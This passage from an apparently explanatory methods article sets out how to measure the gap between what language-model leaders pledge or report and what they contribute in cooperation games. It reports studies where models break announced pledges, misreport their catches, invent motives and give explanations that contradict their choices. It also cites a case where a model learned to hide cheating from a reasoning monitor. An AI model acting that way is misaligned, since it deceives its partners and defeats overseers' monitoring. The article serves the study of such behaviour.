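| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The kings were not told to be selfish, so the power to take without limit was enough by itself to ruin most groups. The chance to misreport had little consistent effect. With it, GPT-5's kings took 59 per cent of what the peasants had left, compared with 38 per cent without it, but o3's took 21 per cent, compared with 42. A king that can take the whole pool has less need to talk the peasants into restraint.

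A model's generosity in one game also may not carry over to another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of a model play a public goods game without messages or a leader. Of the nine models and settings tested, Llama 3.3 70B gave the most, 18.7 tokens out of 20, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, gave 5.4. But when Borah made Llama king, its groups emptied the pool in two rounds.

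## Measuring the gap between what a leader says and does

None of the studies of language-model leaders reports how far each leader's spending fell short of its words. Slumbers and colleagues print examples of talk but not the spending that followed, and Seyedin and colleagues do not separate managers from workers. A researcher who has the messages and the contributions can calculate the gap, but needs a different formula for each kind of statement.

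### Four formulas

For a pledge, an appeal, a self-description and a report, the gaps are

pledge gap = (pledged − given) / leader's endowment

appeal gap = (asked of each follower / follower's endowment) − (given / leader's endowment)

self-description gap = (average given by the claimed type − given) / endowment

report gap = (reported − true amount) / endowment

A positive gap means that the leader did less than its words suggested. When a group harvests a shared stock, taking less is the generous act, so the order of subtraction reverses, and the sustainable harvest can replace the endowment as the divisor. If the sustainable harvest is 6.25 tons, a leader who takes 12 tons and reports 5 has a report gap of (12 − 5) / 6.25, or 1.12. In the lake game of Faulkner and colleagues, the leader reports everyone's catch, so each fisherman in the report needs a separate report gap.

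Dividing by the endowment matters when members have different amounts. Suppose a leader with 40 tokens asks followers with 20 tokens each to give 15, and gives 15 too. There is no gap in tokens, but the leader has asked for 75 per cent of what followers have and given 37.5 per cent of its own, so the appeal gap is 0.375. Which measure is fairer depends on how the leader worded the appeal. "Let's each give 15" sets a standard in tokens, while "let's each give what we can" is closer to asking for a share of each member's endowment.

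A self-description can also conflict with a test score. A leader who claims to be pro-social but has an SVO score of 12 degrees is 10.45 degrees below the dividing line. The formula above uses giving instead of the test score. In Chai's experiment, the pro-self leaders who claimed to be pro-social had an average gap of 0.18, or 0.91 of their 5 tokens. The two measures can disagree; for example, a pro-self leader who gives everything because followers will match it has a low score but no gap in giving. A researcher who assigns an SVO angle to a language-model agent should also give it the test while it plays its role.

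A leader who says "We must all put the fund first" names no amount, so a researcher can't calculate a numerical gap between the statement and what the leader gives. The researcher can compare the leader's giving with the followers' average, but should report this separately, because it doesn't measure how far the leader's giving differs from what the leader asked for.

An average pledge gap can hide how often, and by how much, a leader departs from its pledges. A leader who always pledges 10 tokens but alternates between giving 0 and 20 has an average gap of zero, although it never gives what it pledged. It is therefore better to report the average shortfall, the average excess and the share of pledges broken. The Berlin leaders had an average pledge gap of 0.38, but none was ever 38 per cent short, because the all-or-nothing choice meant they either kept a pledge in full or broke it completely.

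### A worked example

Suppose each player in the five-player game has 20 tokens. The leader says, "I will give 15, and I ask each of you to give 15," but then gives 5, and the followers give 12 each on average. In comparison groups, the leader also gives 5 but says nothing, and the followers give 7 each on average.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge gap | (15 − 5) / 20 | 0.5 |
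| Appeal gap | 15 / 20 − 5 / 20 | 0.5 |
| Leader's part of the pot | 5 / (5 + 4 × 12) | 5 of 53 tokens |
| Steering effect | 4 × (12 − 7) | 20 tokens |
| Leader's return from steering | 0.32 × 20 | 6.4 tokens |
| Leader's saving from breaking the pledge | 0.68 × (15 − 5) | 6.8 tokens |

The steering effect is the change in followers' spending that the leader's message causes, with the leader's own spending held fixed. It is separate from the gaps. If followers had ignored the message and given 7, the pledge gap would still be 0.5 but the steering effect would be zero. If the leader had kept its word and followers had given 12, the gap would be zero and the steering effect could still be 20.

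The leader ends with 31.96 tokens. If it had kept its pledge, it would have ended with 25.16, slightly less than the 25.56 it would have earned by giving 5 and saying nothing. So in this example, the leader gains from persuading the followers only if it then breaks its pledge.

Each follower ends with 24.96 tokens, compared with 23.56 in the silent groups, so the message left each of them 1.4 tokens better off. They would have had 28.16 if the leader had given the promised 15. Whether the leader's message helped or harmed them depends on the comparison, so a study should report both.

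### Recording and coding the statements

To measure a pledge gap, the researcher has to record the pledge before the leader acts, which the order of play in Port of Mars allows. Seyedin and colleagues describe messages as coming before contributions, but under the shortened prompt in their appendix, each agent gives its thinking, messages and contribution in a single reply. If the full prompt works the same way, agents choose their contributions before reading the others' messages for that round, and a leader's words can't influence followers until the next round. Separate calls to the model avoid this problem because the leader can speak and the followers can read the message before everyone decides what to contribute.

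Next, coders need to sort the statements by type and note any amounts. They should not know what the leader gave, which model was speaking or what character it was playing. They may read "I'll do my part" as a broken pledge if they know the leader gave 3 tokens, but as a kept pledge if they know it gave 20. They also need to record conditions, because a leader who says "I will give 15 if you all do" has not broken its word if the followers give 5.

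If a language model does the coding, the researcher should compare a random sample with the work of human coders. Simple agreement is misleading when pledges are rare. Suppose two coders each find 10 pledges in 100 messages, but only 5 of them are the same. They agree on 90 messages, mostly because both saw nothing there. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

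The raw agreement is 90 per cent, but chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Human judgment is a good standard for identifying promises but a poor one for predicting whether speakers will keep them. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) describes research by Chen and Houser in which observers could tell promises from empty talk, but overestimated how often people would keep promises and could not reliably tell which ones they kept. It also describes a study of a high-stakes game show in which conditional or implicit statements were associated with less cooperation than explicit, unconditional ones. Coding these two kinds of statement separately may therefore help predict what speakers do.

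With language models, coders also have to watch for confusion about the rules. *From Apology to Action* (2026) prints exchanges from a two-player game in which Option A meant defection and Option B meant cooperation. In one, Claude proposed that both players choose B, then chose A while its opponent chose B, which looks like an ordinary broken proposal. In another, Claude described both players choosing A as cooperation. Claude may have been misleading its partner, or it may have mixed up the labels. Asking each agent before the game what each option does would help distinguish deception from confusion.

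### A detection rule and its errors

Seyedin and colleagues convert each public message that contains a promise into a number of tokens. If the message names an amount, they use that. If it is vague, a classifier running on GPT-4o-mini labels the implied contribution high, medium or low, and they treat it as a promise of 17.5, 11 or 3.5 tokens. They count a promise as broken if the leader's actual contribution differs from it by more than 5 tokens or 25 per cent.

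The 5-token test never changes the result. Nobody can credibly promise more than 20 tokens, and a quarter of 20 is 5, so any gap above 5 tokens is already more than a quarter of the promise. The table shows which whole-token contributions the rule accepts, assuming it treats giving too much and giving too little alike.

| What the agent says | Treated as | Contributions that keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
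| "I will contribute 20" | 20 | 15 to 20 |
| "I will contribute 15" | 15 | 12 to 18 |
| "I will contribute 4" | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Something vague but generous | 17.5 | 14 to 20 |
| Something vague and moderate | 11 | 9 to 13 |
| Something vague and modest | 3.5 | 3 or 4 |

Under this rule, a leader who pledges 20 tokens can hold back 5, saving 3.4 on net, without breaking a promise. But an agent who hints at a small contribution and gives 2 tokens breaks a promise.

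The paper defines deception as a gap between words and contributions but does not specify whether giving more than pledged counts. If it does, a leader who pledges 15 and gives 20 has deceived the group, because the gap of 5 is more than a quarter of the pledge. That leader misjudged or understated its contribution but did not exploit anyone. Counting only contributions that fall short of the pledge would fix this.

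The rule can also turn an appeal into a broken promise. Seyedin and colleagues give "I believe in cooperation" as an example of an implicit promise, which their method converts into an expected contribution of about 17.5 tokens. A leader who says this and gives 10 is 7.5 tokens short and counts as a liar, although it never said what it would give. "We must all put the fund first" could be scored the same way. Messages that name amounts carry a similar risk. "Let's all contribute 15" is mainly a request, but the software will record it as a pledge unless it checks who is supposed to give the 15 tokens.

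These errors could affect some models more than others. Qwen's overall rate comes from promises that named an amount. Grok, however, sent 657 messages that the study classes as implicit signals of a full contribution, so its record depends heavily on how the classifier labels vague messages.

The classifier, GPT-4o-mini, also belongs to the same model family as GPT-4o, one of the six models it judged. Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause bias. The direction of any bias is unclear, because GPT-4o-mini might classify GPT-4o's messages more accurately than those of other models, or more leniently. Researchers could check for bias by having people and a classifier from another company code the same messages, then comparing the error rates for each model. Classification errors distort the rates even if they affect every model equally, and if they differ between models, they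 can also change which model looks most honest.

The paper also leaves the denominator of these rates unclear. In the methods section, it is the number of messages that contain a promise, but the punishment chart's caption refers to a proportion of all agent messages. If 100 out of 500 messages contain a promise and 10 of those promises turn out false, the rate is 10 per cent by the first definition and 2 per cent by the second.

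Researchers would get a more reliable measure by counting only explicit pledges, checking only for shortfalls, and reporting the results at several tolerances, such as 0, 2 and 5 tokens. They could put vague statements in a separate category without assigning them a number.

### What language models announce and what they choose

Two larger studies avoid vague language by having every announcement name a specific action. Their results still need careful reading, because a high rate of broken announcements can mean quite different things.

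*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six kinds of one-round game. The researchers assigned the announcements, telling each model in a prompt what it and the others had publicly announced, and then asked what it would actually do. On average, the models departed from their assigned announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases.

One of the games was a public goods game with 5 tokens per player and a multiplier of 1.5. The researchers assigned the announcements, using every amount from 0 to 5. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke 83 per cent of them, and Gemini 3 Flash broke 82 or 83 per cent, depending on group size. An agent that always gives nothing would also break 83 per cent, because it would break five of the six possible announcements. These models always or nearly always gave nothing, whatever the announcement. Their scores are therefore weak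 evidence of how they treat promises, particularly since they had not chosen to make any. Qwen3-30B, by contrast, always gave the assigned amount.

Not every departure harmed the group. In one example, a model is one of three fishermen sharing a lake that collapses if they take more than 9 fish in total. The model has announced a catch of 2 and the others 4 each, for a total of 10. By taking only 1, the model saves the lake and earns more itself. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted departures by who would benefit if the others kept their word. Models took 72.9 per cent of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4 per cent of the opportunities to gain at its expense. A study of leaders could likewise distinguish leaders who depart from their announced plans in order to rescue the fund from those who do so to save tokens.

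In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of similar games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action publicly in turn, and then chose privately. Afterwards everyone saw all the announcements and choices. The next table shows results for the public goods game when all five agents were copies of the same model. The average contributions are calculated from average earnings, which equal 5 tokens plus half the average contribution.

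| Model | Announcements broken, first round | Last round | Average given, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 of 5 | 0.1 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0.0 of 5 | 2.1 of 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 of 5 | 0.4 of 5 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude both became much more honest, but only Claude also became more generous. GPT-5.2 closed the gap by announcing that it would give almost nothing. A small pledge gap therefore doesn't show that a leader contributes much, so studies should always report the gap alongside the amounts given.

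The direction of the gap mattered most in a game about five diners who split a bill equally. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all of them do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 each. GPT-5.2 agents did the opposite, ended up ordering the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each. The rate of broken announcements alone makes Llama look slightly worse, at 98.4 per cent compared with 96.7 per cent for GPT-5.2.

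Other researchers compare what models say they value with what they choose, which is close to measuring a self-description gap. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses two terms from economics, "stated preferences" for the principles a model endorses when asked in general terms and "revealed preferences" for the patterns in what it does in specific situations. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models from ten providers to perform the tasks they picked, so that the choices were real. All 20 had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. The paper also cites Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), who found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions.

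The measured gap depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) varied whether models could give a neutral answer instead of choosing one of two options. When models could be neutral in stating their values, those values matched their forced choices in specific situations much better, because weak preferences dropped out. When they could also be neutral in the specific situations, many models kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the match fell to around zero or below. So a researcher who asks a leader to describe its own character should let it say it is unsure, and then observe decisions in which it has to spend tokens.

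### Comparison groups

A leader with a large pledge gap may have the same gap when it isn't leading. To find out what leading adds, one needs to observe the same agent in both roles:

office effect = average gap as leader − average gap as follower

Seyedin and colleagues ran a version of their game in which the manager's job rotated every round, so each of the five agents managed for 4 of the 20 rounds and worked for the other 16. Anyone with the logs could compare an agent's average as manager with its average as worker. The rotation did not depend on how anyone behaved, so a difference between the two averages would be reasonable evidence that the role changed the agent's behavior.

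Elections make this comparison harder, because voters choose the candidates they trust and may do so when the group is already doing well. Faulkner and colleagues' comparison with leaderless groups has a different limitation, because a group under a competitive leader has both a leader and a competitive member, while a leaderless group of ordinary voters has neither. Adding a competitive member to the leaderless groups would separate the effects of the two.

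To measure how much a leader's message steers followers, an experiment must change that message and nothing else. Slumbers and colleagues compared games with and without meetings. Removing the meetings silenced everyone, so the comparison measured the effect of the whole conversation. A cleaner test would silence only the leader. Receiving any message may affect followers, so some groups should get a neutral message of about the same length, such as a description of the schedule.

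Swapping messages can show whether selfish leaders are especially persuasive. A researcher could collect appeals from selfish and generous leaders, fix the leader's contribution at 5 tokens, and show followers one appeal or the other. If followers give 12 tokens after either appeal, the two are equally persuasive. Repeating the test with the leader's contribution fixed at 15 tokens would show whether appeals work better when the leader contributes more.

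Holding the leader's contribution fixed is essential in repeated games. If talkative leaders give 5 and silent leaders give 10, followers who see these amounts will respond to them in the next round, so the difference between the groups will combine the effects of the speech and the contribution. With language-model agents, a researcher can save a game just before the leader speaks and replay it with different words. The closest equivalent with people is to ask each follower how they would respond to every possible message, as Chai did.

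Checking whether followers did what the leader said is not enough to show that the leader influenced them. *When Agents Lie* includes a measure of how often one agent's action matched another's announcement. When Claude and GPT-5.2 shared a table in the dining game, both soon announced and ordered the expensive dish every round. Their actions then matched each other's announcements, but each would have earned more from the expensive dish whatever the other said.

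The same study shows that the followers must be the same in every condition, because how persuasive a leader looks could depend on which model its followers run on. In the dining game, Llama tended to act on announcements, while GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive dish regardless. When one Llama agent announced first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 on average and they earned 2.37.

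### Counting games instead of rounds

Members of a group react to each other, so each game counts as one independent observation, however many decisions it contains. If a leader breaks a pledge in round 2 and four followers stop giving for the next eight rounds, the 32 low contributions all belong to the same observation.

How precise a result looks depends heavily on whether decisions within the same game are treated as independent. For each model and type of game, Shi and colleagues ran 20 games in which five copies of the model played ten rounds, giving 1,000 decisions. GPT-5.2 broke 25.5 per cent of its announcements in the public goods game. If all 1,000 decisions were independent, the standard error would be 1.4 percentage points. If everyone in a game always behaved alike, there would be only 20 independent observations and the standard error would be nearly 10 points. The true standard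 error lies between these two figures. Calculating one average per game and analyzing those 20 averages is a simple way to account for similar behavior within games.

The same applies to the steering effect. Suppose followers' average contribution has a standard deviation of 4 tokens across groups. With 20 groups that hear the leader and 20 that don't, the 5-token difference in the worked example has a standard error of about 1.3, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With two groups in each condition, the standard error is 4 and the difference could easily be due to chance, however many rounds the groups play.

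Researchers should repeat the experiment with several prompt wordings to check whether the gap and the steering effect persist. A leader told to "maximize your own total earnings" may talk differently from one told to "do well in the game", even if the payoffs are identical. Running more games with the same prompt would not show whether the result depends on the wording.

### What written reasoning can show about motive

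*When Agents Lie* distinguishes four cases using the private plans that agents write before they speak. The cases below are for a leader who pledges 15 tokens.

| Private plan | Pledge | Given | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 15 | Honest throughout |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | Planned to break the pledge and did |
| 15 | 15 | 3 | Broke the pledge without having planned to |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | Planned to break the pledge but kept it |

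The study's premeditation rate is

premeditation rate = broken announcements that already differed from the plan / all broken announcements

In the public goods game, this rate was between 92 and 95 per cent for all three models. In a game where everyone would lose unless one member volunteered, it was only 4.5 per cent for GPT-5.2. That model usually announced the action it planned, then did something else after hearing the others.

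When actions are amounts, the printed formula should also require the action to match the plan. If an agent plans to give 0, announces 5 and gives 3, the formula counts this as premeditated because the announcement differed from the plan. The paper's text excludes such cases because the plan did not predict the action.

The prompts may have raised the rate as well. The planning prompt asks the agent separately what it will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the two can differ. The final prompt shows the agent its plan again just before it chooses. In the sample prompt, that plan is to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one. An agent that follows the plan may be continuing the text in front of it. Running some games without showing the plan again would show how much this matters. Shi and colleagues describe their measure as self-reported premeditation and warn that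 the plans may not reflect the process that produces the choice.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* gives an example of an unreliable explanation. In a fishing game, the researchers assigned Claude Sonnet 4.5 an announcement of 0 fish, and it took 5. It explained, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more." Anyone who saw only this explanation would have taken it for a confession, but Claude had invented the motive, because the researchers had chosen the announcement. The model that graded the explanations gave this one the highest score for strategic awareness.

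Another printed explanation contradicts the recorded choice. Qwen3-30B's explanation supports keeping its announcement and gives 0 fish as the optimal catch, but the recorded catch is 5. The researchers sampled each decision five times and used the most common answer, so the explanation may come from a sample with a different answer. Whether or not it does, it cannot explain the catch of 5.

An explanation without deceptive reasoning is also weak evidence that a model did not intend to deceive. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to grade 20,428 explanations that models gave for departing from their announcements, and concluded that most models break promises without showing awareness of it. Half of the explanations never mentioned the announcement. But the prompt asked for "brief reasoning", and a short answer may leave out the broken promise even if the model took it into account. Some companies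 also filter the reasoning that outsiders can see.

The conclusion also depends on which scores count as unaware. The middle score covers explanations that acknowledge the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". If only the two scores below it count as unaware, unaware explanations are a majority for just four of the nine models. The grader was not blind, since it saw what each model had announced and done, and it came from the same family as three of the models it graded. It also graded no cases in which a model kept its word, so there is no way to tell whether models mention their announcements less when they break them.

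Researchers can test whether written reasoning influences an answer by changing the reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews several such tests. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. Chen and colleagues gave models six kinds of hint and found that the models' reasoning often misrepresented how they had reached their answers. The review also describes an experiment in which one model monitored another's reasoning for signs of cheating. Under too much training pressure, the monitored model learned to cheat while hiding its intent. A leader that learns from penalties on its written plans might likewise write plans that look more innocent without becoming more honest.

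Measurements of this kind have some of the same problems as the classifier for promises. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) is about how much the results depend on the classifier that judges the reasoning. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) instead looks for motivated reasoning in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), before and after the model writes its reasoning.

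A researcher could directly test whether a selfish leader's plan influences its spending by editing the plan. Suppose the leader writes that it will ask for 15 tokens and give 3. The researcher changes the 3 to 15, leaves everything else alone, and lets the leader continue. If the leader now gives 15, the plan influences its spending. If it still gives 3, something else determines its contribution, perhaps the character in its prompt, and the plan is poor evidence of why it gave so little. A change in spending would show only that the leader acts on what it wrote. To find out whether it makes generous appeals because it intends to give little, the researcher would have to change the intended contribution before the leader speaks and see whether the appeal changes too.
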